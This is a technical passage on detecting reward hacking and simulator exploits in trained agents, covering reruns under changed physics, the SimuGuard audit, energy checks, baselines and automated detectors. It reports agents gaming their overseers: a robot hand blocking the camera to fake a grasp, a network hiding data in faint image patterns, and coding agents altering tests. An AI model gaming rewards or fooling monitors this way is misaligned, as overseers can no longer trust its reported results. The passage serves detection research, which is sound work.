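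No published experiment seems to isolate these effects in a network trained to copy an entropy-maximising planner. The closest evidence concerns human demonstrators who had too much information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play 200 levels of Maze and Heist, 20 times each. Some players saw the whole level, while "blindfolded" players saw only their immediate surroundings. The recordings showed the full screen in both cases, so the networks trained on them received the same kind of input.

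Both networks came close to the maximum score on their training levels. On new levels, the network that copied blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the score of the one that copied fully informed players fell slightly. Blindfolded players took longer, averaging 51.6 steps in Maze against 28.6, so their recordings also contained more data. To rule out the extra data as the explanation, Zisselman and colleagues trained a network on 4,600 recordings of fully informed players, which matched the total number of steps in 2,000 recordings of blindfolded players, but it still overfitted.

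They also derived an upper limit on how far the imitating network can fall short of the best policy for each level. One of its terms grows in proportion to

√(I/m)

Here I is the mutual information between the level and what the demonstrator bases decisions on, and m is the number of levels. Cutting I to a quarter halves this term, as does quadrupling m. Recording more demonstrations of the same levels doesn't reduce it. The proof assumes the demonstrator makes no random choices, so it applies better to a planner with too much information than to one with random sampling errors.

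A further experiment added noise to what the demonstrator saw. People guided a robot arm that inserted pegs into holes of two shapes, and a network learned from 400 recordings per condition. Zisselman and colleagues then tested it on two new shapes:

| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | State entropy of the demonstrations | Network's success on the two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
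| Clear images | 100% | 3.17 | 20% and 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 3.26 | 96% and 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 3.39 | 58% and 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 3.46 | 21% and 54% |
| Images with the hole masked | 100% | 3.52 | 100% and 96% |

The entropy of the demonstrations rises with each row, but the network's success does not. Masking the hole made people search methodically, and the network learned to search. Very strong noise produced almost as much entropy, but much of it came from people who could not see well enough to do the task, so state entropy alone can't be used to tell a useful search from fumbling.

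### Action entropy and noisy observations

A policy can also overfit to observations that are cleaner in training than in use. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin tested whether an action-entropy bonus protects against this. They trained PPO agents to control two simulated chaotic systems, Lorenz (a simplified model of convection) and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (an equation used to model flame fronts). For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five bonus strengths, including zero. The bonus fell to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the agents trained on the task alone after that.

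They then added random noise to the agents' observations and measured the relative rise in cost. If an agent's cost goes from 100 to 130, the rise is 0.3. In the Lorenz system, the cost generally rose less for agents trained with a stronger bonus. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, robustness improved as the bonus increased to an intermediate strength and then worsened, especially at the strongest setting.

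The networks' weights may explain this. Each layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors limits how much the whole network can magnify a difference. If each of two layers can at most triple a difference, noise of 0.1 can shift the output by up to 0.9. If each can at most double it, the limit is 0.4. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that, as the bonus increased, this product changed much as the loss of robustness did, falling in the Lorenz system and falling then rising in the other. This correlation across 50 agents per system does not prove that smaller weights caused the robustness, but it suggests that an early bonus can have a lasting effect on the kind of solution an agent finds.

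Older evidence is less favourable to entropy bonuses. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained agents without noise to balance a pole on a cart, then disturbed their observations, their actions or the pole itself. Soft Actor-Critic, which has an action-entropy bonus, was not clearly more robust than PPO. Under sudden, lasting disturbances, it did slightly better at low strengths but failed sooner as the strength increased. The two algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the bonus than the experiments that varied it within PPO. Still, an entropy bonus evidently does not guarantee robustness.

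Both studies concern task-trained agents with an action-entropy bonus. They tell us little about agents trained only to maximise state-visitation or path entropy.

### Reducing overfitting

More training seeds make memorising harder because the policy has to recognise and store more levels, while a general rule stays the same size. If the limit derived for imitation roughly applies here, going from 200 levels to 5,000 would divide its term for unfamiliar levels by five. But the new seeds must vary the features that a shortcut could rely on. If the coin is always on the right, thousands of CoinRun levels would still reward an agent for always going right.

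Fresh noise in every run prevents a memorised sequence from working reliably. Atari games commonly use *sticky actions*. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version in which the game has a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A list of 20 actions, each different from the one before, then has only a 0.3% chance of being carried out exactly (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). According to *Dopamine* (2018), sticky actions usually lower the scores of standard task-reward agents but don't stop them learning. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) found that agents with an intrinsic curiosity reward behaved much as they had without the noise.

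*STORI* (2025), which classifies kinds of randomness in environments, notes that sticky actions affect only things the agent's actions can influence. If an enemy always appears at step 300, a policy can still memorise the timing.

For an entropy-maximising agent, the noise added by sticky actions can become a source of reward. When the agent picks a new action, the environment executes it with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If the two actions lead to different states, the entropy of the next state is 0.56 nats, whereas an agent that repeats its last action gets none. A path-entropy objective that rewards unpredictable next states would therefore reward an agent for constantly switching actions. A designer who adds sticky actions should leave the next-state term out of the reward or check how much of the entropy comes from chance.

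Noise can also make the task too hard to learn. Agents that Glossop and colleagues trained with noise generally did worse than those trained without it, even in noisy tests. Adding noise to the observations during training reduced scores almost to zero. Training for up to 2 million steps with noise on the pole didn't help. This result and the peg experiment suggest increasing noise gradually and checking that the agent still learns.

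Selection bias remains even with more seeds or fresh noise, because someone still has to choose a policy using noisy estimates. The remedy is to use separate data for training, selection and scoring. In the example of 1,000 equally good policies, the researcher could take the ten with the highest estimates and test each again on new seeds, with 16 times as many runs per policy as before. This adds only 16% to the number of runs in the first comparison. The standard error falls to 0.025 nats, and the policy with the highest new estimate will appear only about 0.04 nats better than it is. She can remove that remaining bias by scoring the chosen policy again on seeds not used for training or selection, and reporting that result even if it is lower.

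## Detecting shortcuts by rerunning the policy under changed conditions

One way to detect shortcuts is to change something that should not matter, rerun the policy and check whether its score drops. Testing on fresh seeds is one example. Another is having the simulator compute motion in smaller time steps. A robot that really explores a building should still visit about as many rooms, but if the variety in its behaviour comes from an integration error, its score should fall.

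*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), which trains a robotic fish, suggests why such tests are needed. A low-fidelity simulator is reliable only over a limited range of motion, and a policy can earn more reward by leaving that range, because the simulator omits physics that would have penalised it there.

The policy must stay fixed between runs. An agent that retrains under the new conditions may find a new shortcut, and its score is then weak evidence about the old one.

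### Changing how the simulator computes motion

A smaller time step exposes integration and contact errors. The tester also has to change the number of physics steps per action, so that the policy makes the same number of decisions per second. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gives the policy's rate as 1/(physics step × physics steps per action). A physics step of 0.005 seconds with four steps per action gives 50 decisions a second, and so does a physics step of 0.002 seconds with ten. If the tester used 0.002 seconds but kept four steps per action, the policy would act 125 times a second, and that alone could change the score. The program should also record states for the entropy estimate at the same moments as in the original run.

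Halving the step twice helps because false entropy from the spring described earlier roughly halves each time, while real variety stays about the same. The false energy from a foot that sinks into the floor falls to about a quarter with each halving, because it depends on the square of the depth.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, lengthened the physics step of a simulated walking humanoid from about 0.003 to 0.017 seconds, kept the decision rate the same and retrained the policy three times. Joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold, which they attribute to brief contact forces that smaller steps average out. They calculated acceleration from differences in position, so some of the rise may come from the measurement. The result shows how sensitive joint acceleration can be to the time step, but it doesn't show that any fixed policy was exploiting that sensitivity.

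Switching to another integrator at the same time step also exposes integration errors, and is useful when smaller steps would take too long. Semi-implicit Euler is a reasonable replacement for explicit Euler, but fully implicit Euler damps real motion and so can lower the score of a sound policy. Any two valid integrators should agree as the step shrinks, so a difference that persists at very small steps probably has a cause other than integration error.

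Rerunning the policy in higher precision exposes rewards that come from rounding. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits and double precision keeps 53, so switching from single to double shrinks a flicker in the last digit by a factor of 2²⁹. If the reward is the plain logarithm of distance, a robot whose state only flickers in the last digit loses 29 ln 2 = 20.1 nats per coordinate, while a robot that walks a metre loses almost nothing. The program must use double precision throughout, including where it stores states for the estimator.

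### Changing the physics engine

Rerunning the policy in another physics engine usually changes the integrator, the contact model and the default settings all at once. This can expose faults that no setting in the original engine would reveal, but it also makes the result harder to interpret.

*UniLab* (2026) trained policies in two physics engines and ran each policy in both, averaging each score over 100 episodes. It kept the reward weights and input scaling from training so that only the physics changed, then compared each policy's score in the other engine with its score in the engine it was trained in. These policies scored only slightly lower in the other engine, whichever one they were trained in.

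Other policies usually fail under the changed conditions. In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained only in the Genesis simulator had a success rate of 12.1% in MuJoCo. Such a low rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting a simulator fault. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) notes that engines differ enough for parameters fitted in one to be wrong in another. For example, *SKooP* (2026) reports that the Isaac Gym simulator sets the inertia of a motor's rotor to zero by default, and that the same value in MuJoCo makes the robot fail. When the MuJoCo tests used a small positive inertia by default, none of the reported runs failed.

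The tester can tell a mismatch from a shortcut by changing one parameter at a time in the second engine until the score recovers. If a plausible rotor inertia restores the score, the policy was probably sound. If the score recovers only when the tester copies something impossible from the first engine, such as a wall that objects can pass through, the policy was exploiting a fault.

Policies can exploit errors in a learned simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained networks to simulate a four-legged robot, using 10,000 recorded moments of walking with no falls. It then trained policies inside those networks. In most of the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine.

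The audit also found that the failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy supplied by the original simulator's developers. This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the falls alone, because it shows that the policies were operating where the simulator had no data. However, these policies were trained to perform a task, not to maximise entropy.

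### Changing the seeds and the actions

Rerunning a policy on new seeds can show that it memorised its levels or was selected because of a lucky score. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) borrows two checks from research on image recognition. One tests whether a model has fitted a fixed test set, and the other tests whether it has fitted a narrow range of test conditions. For an agent, the first check uses fresh levels from the same generator, and the second uses levels with a changed feature, such as wall colour. A policy that passes the first check and fails the second has probably learned a cue that the generator never varied.

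If the program uses separate seeds for the level and for the policy's random choices, the tester can change them one at a time. A score that falls only on new levels suggests memorisation. If the score falls when only the policy's seed changes, that suggests the original run was lucky. Neither change exposes a fault present in every level.

Randomly repeating the agent's actions exposes memorised sequences and tricks that need exact timing. The usual method is the sticky-action rule described earlier. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* found that this rule separates the Brute, which memorises sequences, from agents that have learned more robust behaviour.

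A policy normally loses some of its score under changed conditions, although scores occasionally seemed to rise in the *Dopamine* experiments, where the stronger of two learning algorithms stayed ahead. A loss is therefore suspicious when it is much larger than a comparable policy's. Glossop and colleagues found that their agents tolerated disturbances to actions better than disturbances to observations or to the physics. A policy whose score collapses when a few actions repeat may well depend on precise timing, though a delicate task can also require that. If the score measures entropy, the repeated actions can hide a loss because they add variety themselves.

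Blind replay tests whether the policy needs to see anything. The tester records the actions from one run and plays them back without showing the agent its surroundings. On the same seed of a deterministic simulator, the replay should match exactly whatever the policy has learned, so this only checks the recording. The informative comparison is on a new seed:

| Live policy on the new seed | Recorded actions on the new seed | Likely explanation |
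|---|---|---|
| Scores well | Score badly | The policy responds to what it observes |
| Scores well | Score well | The score does not require observations |
| Scores badly | Score badly | The policy memorised its training levels or is fragile |

The second row would include a robot that trembles in place, because the same trembling earns the same reward anywhere. It would also include a sound policy in an empty arena where a fixed route covers everything, so the tester still has to look at the behaviour to tell the two apart.

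### A protocol and a threshold

A tester can combine these changes as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the score and the estimator's settings before any rerun.
2. Run the policy on at least 20 unseen seeds under the original conditions, and calculate the mean score and the standard deviation s between seeds.
3. Make one change at a time and run the policy on the same number of seeds, n.
4. Investigate any change that lowers the mean by more than 3s√(2/n).
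5. Repeat the flagged changes with a reference policy, such as random actions, to see whether every score falls.

The square root appears because both means contain sampling error. If s is 0.2 nats and n is 20, the threshold is 3 × 0.2 × √0.1 = 0.19 nats. A fall from 3.0 to 2.9 nats could easily be chance, but a fall to 2.5 needs an explanation. The multiplier is 3 because several changes are tested. With seven changes, a multiplier of 2 would wrongly flag a sound policy about 15% of the time, compared with about 1% for a multiplier of 3. Using four times as many seeds would halve the threshold. If the objective pools states across runs, each score must come from a separate batch of runs.

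To support a claim about a training method, researchers need several trained policies as well as several test seeds. Fu and colleagues' method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% in one long training run, compared with an earlier method. Over three new training runs, the reduction was 7.2% and could have been chance (p = 0.45). When they moved their policy to another engine, IsaacLab, the advantage was 2.2%, within the noise. The three-run result suggests that the method may have had little benefit in the original engine, so the small advantage in IsaacLab does not show that changing engines removed a large one.

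### SimuGuard

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of this kind. It used SimuGuard, a program that attaches to existing tests of simulated robots, mainly to study LingBot-VA and HyVLA, two policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. These are not entropy-maximising agents, and the study mostly concerns policies that lose points because of artefacts rather than exploit them.

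In one episode, LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The jump fell between two camera frames, so a video would not have shown what launched the can.

Before each physics step, SimuGuard stores the commands to the motors. After the step, it stores the position and velocity of every body and the depth and force of every contact. To check that this didn't disturb the simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared runs with recording on and off, and all 59 objects they tracked moved identically.

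A detector then looks for contact artefacts in three stages:

- **Sudden motion.** The object has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
- **Gravity.** The detector calculates the speed √(2g∆z) that the object would gain by falling through the height it dropped, ∆z. It keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. After a 10-centimetre drop, which gives 1.4 metres per second, the object must exceed 2.1.
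- **Carriers.** If the robot pushes a basket, the bread inside moves too. The detector discards the event if the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as the body that carried it.

The detector lists events for people to inspect. In the can task, five engineers judged 37 of 40 detected events to be physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult ordinary cases. The detector did much worse on two other benchmarks, where only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked marked real artefacts.

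Replay has to be exact so that any later difference comes from the change under test. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. It can't start partway through because the engine keeps hidden information about contacts, and restoring a saved state during contact made trajectories differ by millimetres to centimetres. Omitting the commanded gripper opening also caused errors. In 12 failed bowl-stacking episodes, replay gave the right outcome every time when it restored this value, but only 7 times when it didn't. With these details in place, all 96 failures in one check matched the recording exactly.

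Finally, SimuGuard reruns an episode with one parameter changed. The change begins 0.1 seconds before the artefact, so everything up to that point is identical. Zhou and colleagues tried each change on all 37 can-task episodes that contained an artefact, of which 21 were failures and 16 were successes:

| Change | Failures that became successes (of 21) | Median peak speed of the can, all 37 episodes (m/s) |
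|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies to 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 |
| Make the can ten times as heavy | 14 | 3.72 |
| Use more solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 |

The limit worked best, which suggested that the problem came from how the engine handles overlaps. More iterations should make a solver more accurate, but the can still flew out fast because the solver was resolving an overlap that did not exist.

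### Tracing and repairing the fault

At the moment of ejection, the physics engine, PhysX, registered a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket wall, but Zhou and colleagues calculated that the pieces involved were typically 15 millimetres apart. The engine removed the supposed overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

The false contact came from a fixed threshold. To find the closest points of two shapes, PhysX builds small triangles and rejects any that appear too thin to be useful. It rejects a right-angled triangle if the square of the product of its two shorter sides, in metres, is below 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. If the shorter sides are both 1.8 centimetres, the result is 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine rejects the triangle even though it isn't thin. The search then stops early and can return points on the wrong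 side of a thin wall.

Several of the simpler tests could have missed this fault. Higher precision would not remove it if the threshold stayed the same. A smaller time step might even make the ejection faster, because the engine would clear the same false overlap in less time.

A later version of PhysX uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶. When Zhou and colleagues put that value into the older version, all 20 false contacts they had traced disappeared and four real ones remained.

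The effect was concentrated in five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA had failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact. In new runs with the repaired engine, it succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine. Episodes with an artefact fell from 12 to none. On 39 other tasks, its successes hardly changed, going from 721 to 719 out of 780.

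The rise from 89 to 98 may not reflect a real improvement. Of the 83 seeds the engines shared, eight succeeded only after the repair and two only before it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A larger test with HyVLA gives stronger evidence, with successes rising from 179 to 196 out of 200. The repair also brought the ranking of five policies much closer to their ranking on a real robot, raising the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.97.

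### Testing a policy that profits from artefacts

A run can contain an artefact but fail for another reason. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 40 failures with the speed limit applied only to the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artefact to 0.2 seconds after it, and 21 became successes.

They also replayed 19 successes that contained an artefact, and 10 of them failed. In the can task, an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket, so the fault had helped the policy. LingBot-VA's score rose from 216 to 227 out of 260 after counting both the failures that became successes and the successes that became failures. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artefact, and no outcome changed.

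The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, triggered the same ejections, so LingBot-VA had not necessarily learned to exploit the fault. A learned exploit should become more common during training and occur more often than with scripted or random actions.

The same replay would work for an entropy-maximising agent. Suppose a robot arm earns its reward by making the engine throw a box around a room. The tester records many runs and flags those in which the box gains speed that neither the arm nor gravity explains. She replays the flagged runs with the same motor commands but a limit on the separation speed, substitutes the replays for the originals and recalculates the entropy. If the box reached 50 cells equally often before the substitution and only five cells equally often after it, the entropy falls from 3.91 to 1.61 nats. The limit should make almost no difference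 to the unflagged runs.

She should then run the live policy in a repaired engine. A replay can't adapt when the box fails to fly, but the policy might push it by hand and recover much of its score. The detector would also need changes, since it tracks the task's objects and would miss a robot that propels itself by jittering its feet. Nobody seems to have published this test on an agent trained purely to maximise entropy.

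### What reruns can miss or wrongly flag

Many systems are chaotic, so any change eventually produces a different trajectory. If small differences double every tenth of a second, a rounding error of 10⁻¹² metres grows to a metre in about four seconds. When Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the repaired engine, the motion diverged from the recording between steps 3,499 and 5,322. In the episode with the flying can, the can was not ejected until around step 11,000.

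Changing the conditions of a single run can alter its outcome for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault. In the can task, two runs that had failed without an artefact succeeded when the speed limit applied from the first step. Testers should either make the change just before the suspicious event, as SimuGuard does, or compare the distribution of scores over many seeds.

Moving a policy to another simulator might leave a fault in place if both simulators use the same physics engine. SAPIEN, which runs the RoboTwin benchmark with the flying can, and Isaac Lab both use PhysX. Different engines can also share an error. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 overlapping positions, PhysX threw it in 91% of them and MuJoCo threw it in 5%, but MuJoCo's figure rose to 42% with a stiffer contact setting. Some faults have nothing to do with the engine. The hide-and-seek agents could surf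 on boxes because of how the designers defined movement, and that definition would carry over to any engine.

Scoring errors can also go undetected across reruns. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task and found that they sometimes recorded false successes. Changing the physics may not expose a faulty checker or entropy estimator if every rerun uses the same one.

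Finally, a sound policy can fail because the change affects something it legitimately needs. When Zhou and colleagues kept the speed limit on throughout, LingBot-VA's success at placing objects in a basket fell from 18 to 10 of 20, even though only two of the original episodes contained an artefact. In a simpler case, Fu and colleagues moved their reward to a smaller humanoid robot. The reward included a bonus for staying upright that required the body to be at least 1.1 metres high, but the new robot could never earn it because its standing height was 0.793 metres.

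## Detecting shortcuts by measuring again and inspecting the behaviour

Reruns can leave errors in the entropy estimator undetected, so a tester should also apply other measures to the runs she already has. This requires no change to the simulator and often no new runs.

### Scoring the same runs with another estimator

The second estimator should make different errors from the one that supplied the reward. For example, if the reward was based on distances between neighbouring states, the tester can divide the state space into cells and count the visits to each, repeating the count with several cell sizes.

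Suppose two robots each supply 10,000 position readings in a regular grid of 100 by 100. One explores a floor 10 metres square, so its readings are 10 centimetres apart. The other jitters within a patch 10 centimetres square, so its readings are a millimetre apart. Their entropies, in nats, are:

| Cell width | Exploring robot | Jittering robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 9.21 | 9.21 | 0 |
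| 1 cm | 9.21 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 10 cm | 9.21 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 1 m | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

With millimetre cells, each reading falls in its own cell, so both robots have the maximum entropy, ln 10,000. The difference between the robots is greatest with 10-centimetre cells and smaller with metre-wide cells, because those also hide some of the real movement. A single coarse count could therefore understate how much the robots differ.

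The jittering robot scores zero only if its whole patch lies inside one cell. If the patch covers a corner where four cells meet, the robot scores ln 4 = 1.39 nats even with metre-wide cells. The tester can shift the grid by half a cell in both directions, count again and keep the lower score.

Regular spacing needs a different test. In the corridor example, a robot inflated a nearest-neighbour estimate from 2.30 to 3.57 nats by recording its positions exactly 1 centimetre apart. If the tester keeps a random tenth of those positions and applies the same formula, the estimate falls to about 2.57. Randomly scattered positions would give about 2.30 both before and after this reduction, so a large fall shows that the spacing had inflated the estimate.

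The tester should also measure exploration in coordinates that the reward did not use. Joseph and colleagues trained their agents on images but measured exploration from the simulator's record of the state. For the four-legged robot, they divided the maze into cells and calculated the share of reachable cells that the robot's torso entered at least once, so new wall colours couldn't raise the score.

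This kind of coverage doesn't measure how long the agent spends in each cell. A robot that enters each of 100 cells once and stands still for the rest of a 10,000-step run has full coverage but an entropy of only 0.10 nats, so both measures are worth reporting.

### Measuring how much the actions determine

A recording can make an agent look influential when it isn't, so separating the variety the agent causes from the variety due to chance takes care. Suppose a screen shows a random digit and the agent presses the button labelled with that digit. The button does nothing, and the digit stays on the screen. The button pressed and the next screen always match, so their mutual information is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, although the agent has no influence on the screen.

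The tester can measure influence by replaying the recorded actions from the same starting state with new random events. In this example, the buttons no longer match the digits, and the mutual information falls to zero. In a working lift, the same buttons would still lead to the same floors.

Small samples inflate the estimated mutual information between action sequences and final states by roughly (a − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats, where a is the number of different action sequences, s is the number of possible final states and n is the number of runs. With 10 action sequences, 10 final states and 200 runs, this gives 0.20 nats even if the actions have no effect. The tester can check for this by pairing each action sequence with the final state of a randomly chosen run and recalculating. Any mutual information that remains is due to the sample size.

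A high value still doesn't show that the influence is useful. For skill-discovery agents, the tester should also measure the distance between the skills' end states, since ten skills that end a millimetre apart can reach the maximum value.

### Checking energy and other physical limits

A real robot can't gain more energy than its motors supply. Suppose a 2-kilogram robot has eight motors of 10 watts each. In a physics step of 0.01 seconds, they can supply at most 0.8 joules, enough to take the robot from rest to 0.89 metres per second. If the simulated robot goes from rest to 2 metres per second in one step, it has gained 4 joules, and at least 3.2 of them need another explanation. The calculation must include energy stored in springs, energy from changes in height and the energy of any object the robot touches.

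A limit on how much energy can change per step can miss errors that build up gradually. The spring simulated with explicit Euler gains 1% of its energy per step, so a 5% limit would never flag it, but its energy grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. A 0.5% limit would catch this, but would also flag semi-implicit Euler, whose energy can change by up to about 1% in a step although it doesn't grow over time. Comparing average energy over whole cycles avoids both mistakes.

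The tester has to compare the energy with what friction should have left, because checking only that energy never rises can miss an integration error. In the earlier example, friction exactly cancelled the integration error, so the energy stayed constant when it should have fallen by about 63% every second.

When two bodies touch, they shouldn't overlap by much more than the distance a body travels in one step, which was 2 centimetres for the falling foot described earlier. The tester should calculate the depth of the overlap from the bodies' positions and shapes, because the engine's own figure can be wrong, as it was for the can that SimuGuard traced.

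Other checks are even simpler. Listing positions outside the arena would have revealed the hide-and-seek ramps that went through the wall. A momentum check would catch box surfing, because nothing outside the agent and the box pushes them. The position list would miss it, as would an energy check, since the movement action supplies the energy.

### Comparing with idle, random and scripted policies

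An idle policy does nothing, so any variety in its score comes from the environment, the simulator or the estimator. In *Pokémon Red*, an idle agent next to the animated flowers would have collected novelty rewards, which would have exposed the problem before training began.

Idle runs don't reveal noise that the agent has to trigger. To find it, the tester can write one policy for each action that repeats that action throughout. The grid worlds of Joseph and colleagues have seven actions, so this takes seven runs. In the run that repeats "drop", the agent would earn a novelty reward from the changing colours without moving.

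A script can send rapidly alternating commands to a simulated robot's joints, much as the Open Ant team did when checking their simulator. If the script scores as well as the trained policy, a high score evidently doesn't require exploration.

A random policy gives a lower reference point for entropy, and a hand-written explorer can give an upper one. If the explorer visits every reachable cell equally often, no policy can have a higher entropy over those cells. A trained policy that scores higher has either reached cells that should be inaccessible or exploited the estimator.

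When an agent earns both a task reward and an entropy bonus, the program should record them separately. The robot that did the splits earned a growing bonus while making no progress, and the total alone would have hidden this.

### Testing which observations the policy uses

The tester can also replace one of the policy's inputs and see whether the behaviour changes. Values from another run are usually a better replacement than zeros, since the policy may fail on zeros just because it has never encountered a blank input.

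In the earlier example of ten rooms joined by nine doors, a light marks the lever that opens each door. If the tester substitutes lights from other runs, a policy that relies on them chooses the right lever half the time and reaches two rooms on average. A policy that identifies the level from the wall colours and follows a memorised list still reaches all ten, but it fails when the tester substitutes the wall colours instead.

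This test can miss a policy's reliance on an input if another input carries the same information. If the correct lever also hums, a policy that can use either cue will keep its score until the tester replaces both.

*Attribution methods* estimate how much each input contributed to an action, and often display the result as a heat map. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the input would change the action. The gradient can be badly misleading. Suppose the policy's action is tanh(10x), where x is 1 if the exit is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The input x determines which way the agent goes, but at x = 1 the gradient is about 0.00000008 because the function is almost flat there, so x would appear irrelevant.

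A heat map can also highlight the edges and bright areas of an image regardless of what the policy does. To check, the tester can replace the network's weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't describe the trained policy. Heat maps are best treated as suggestions about which inputs to replace.

### Watching recordings

Watching a run is often the quickest way to notice odd behaviour, but a camera records only some moments from one direction. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

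Very small movements don't show up either. If an image 1,000 pixels wide covers a 10-metre room, each pixel covers a centimetre, so a one-millimetre tremor is practically invisible. Dharna and colleagues describe a network that exploited a similar limit when turning aerial photographs into maps and back. It hid details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. One patch of map looked plain grey but contained the positions of black dots on a roof.

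Brief events can fall between video frames. At 30 frames per second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, long enough for eight physics steps of 4 milliseconds. A joint that vibrates exactly 30 times a second can look still, because every frame shows it in the same position. Plots of speed and contact force at every physics step would show both problems, as would a slow-motion video rendered from the recorded states.

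Some researchers use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge recordings automatically. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) receives 16 frames per run, so the frames from a 10-second run would be more than half a second apart. When asked for a yes or no, it reported success too often. Accepting a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled runs, but a stricter threshold can't show what happened between frames.

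Video judges also make mistakes about events that are easy to see. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave a robot 2 out of 5 even though it had opened the drawer as instructed. The model gave full marks to another robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy should have been placed.

### How well automated detectors perform

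*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six automated detectors on agents in video games, robot simulations and grid worlds. Three experts judged that 21.3% of 2,156 runs exploited the reward. Together, the detectors caught 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of their flags were correct, which implies that they wrongly flagged about 6% of the other runs.

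A 6% false-alarm rate matters more when exploits are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained an exploit, detectors with the same rates would catch about 82 of them and raise about 600 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

These results also don't transfer easily to agents that only maximise entropy. Two of the detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective, which such agents usually lack. Another flags action sequences that are improbable under a model of normal behaviour, so it might flag an agent for doing what its reward encourages. The detector for environment bugs flags scores far outside the usual range, so it could miss a bug that most trained policies exploit.

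Detectors can do better when they can read the agent's work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems with tests they could see and alter, then asked language models to judge the solutions. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known shortcuts. But the whole dataset had only 12 known shortcuts, and people did not check every solution that the judges passed.

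An overall accuracy figure can also hide failure on the one exploit that matters. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a video judge called Robometer scored its attempts. In randomly chosen pairs of one success and one failure, the success scored higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer attempts were only about 17% of failures, and successes outscored the other failures about 91% of the time.

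### When the detector becomes the reward

If a designer penalises whatever a good detector flags during training, the agent earns more reward by avoiding the flag, whether or not it gives up the shortcut.

When Luo and colleagues trained the robot to raise Robometer's score, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. A researcher who checked only the judge's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

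Their explanation applies to other rewards as well. Training makes a type of run more frequent if it scores better than the runs it can replace, even if it isn't the best type. With a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the best new frequency of each type is proportional to its old frequency times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a program scores each run separately for variety and β is 1:

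| Type of run | Score | Frequency before | Frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores | 3.0 | 10% | 44% |
| Jitters | 2.5 | 10% | 27% |
| Stands still | 0.5 | 80% | 29% |

The reward correctly ranks exploring above jittering, but jittering still becomes almost three times as common because it mainly replaces standing still.

A tester can make this calculation before training by labelling runs from the initial policy by type and comparing the average score of each type. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two. The check can't detect an exploit that is absent from the initial runs.

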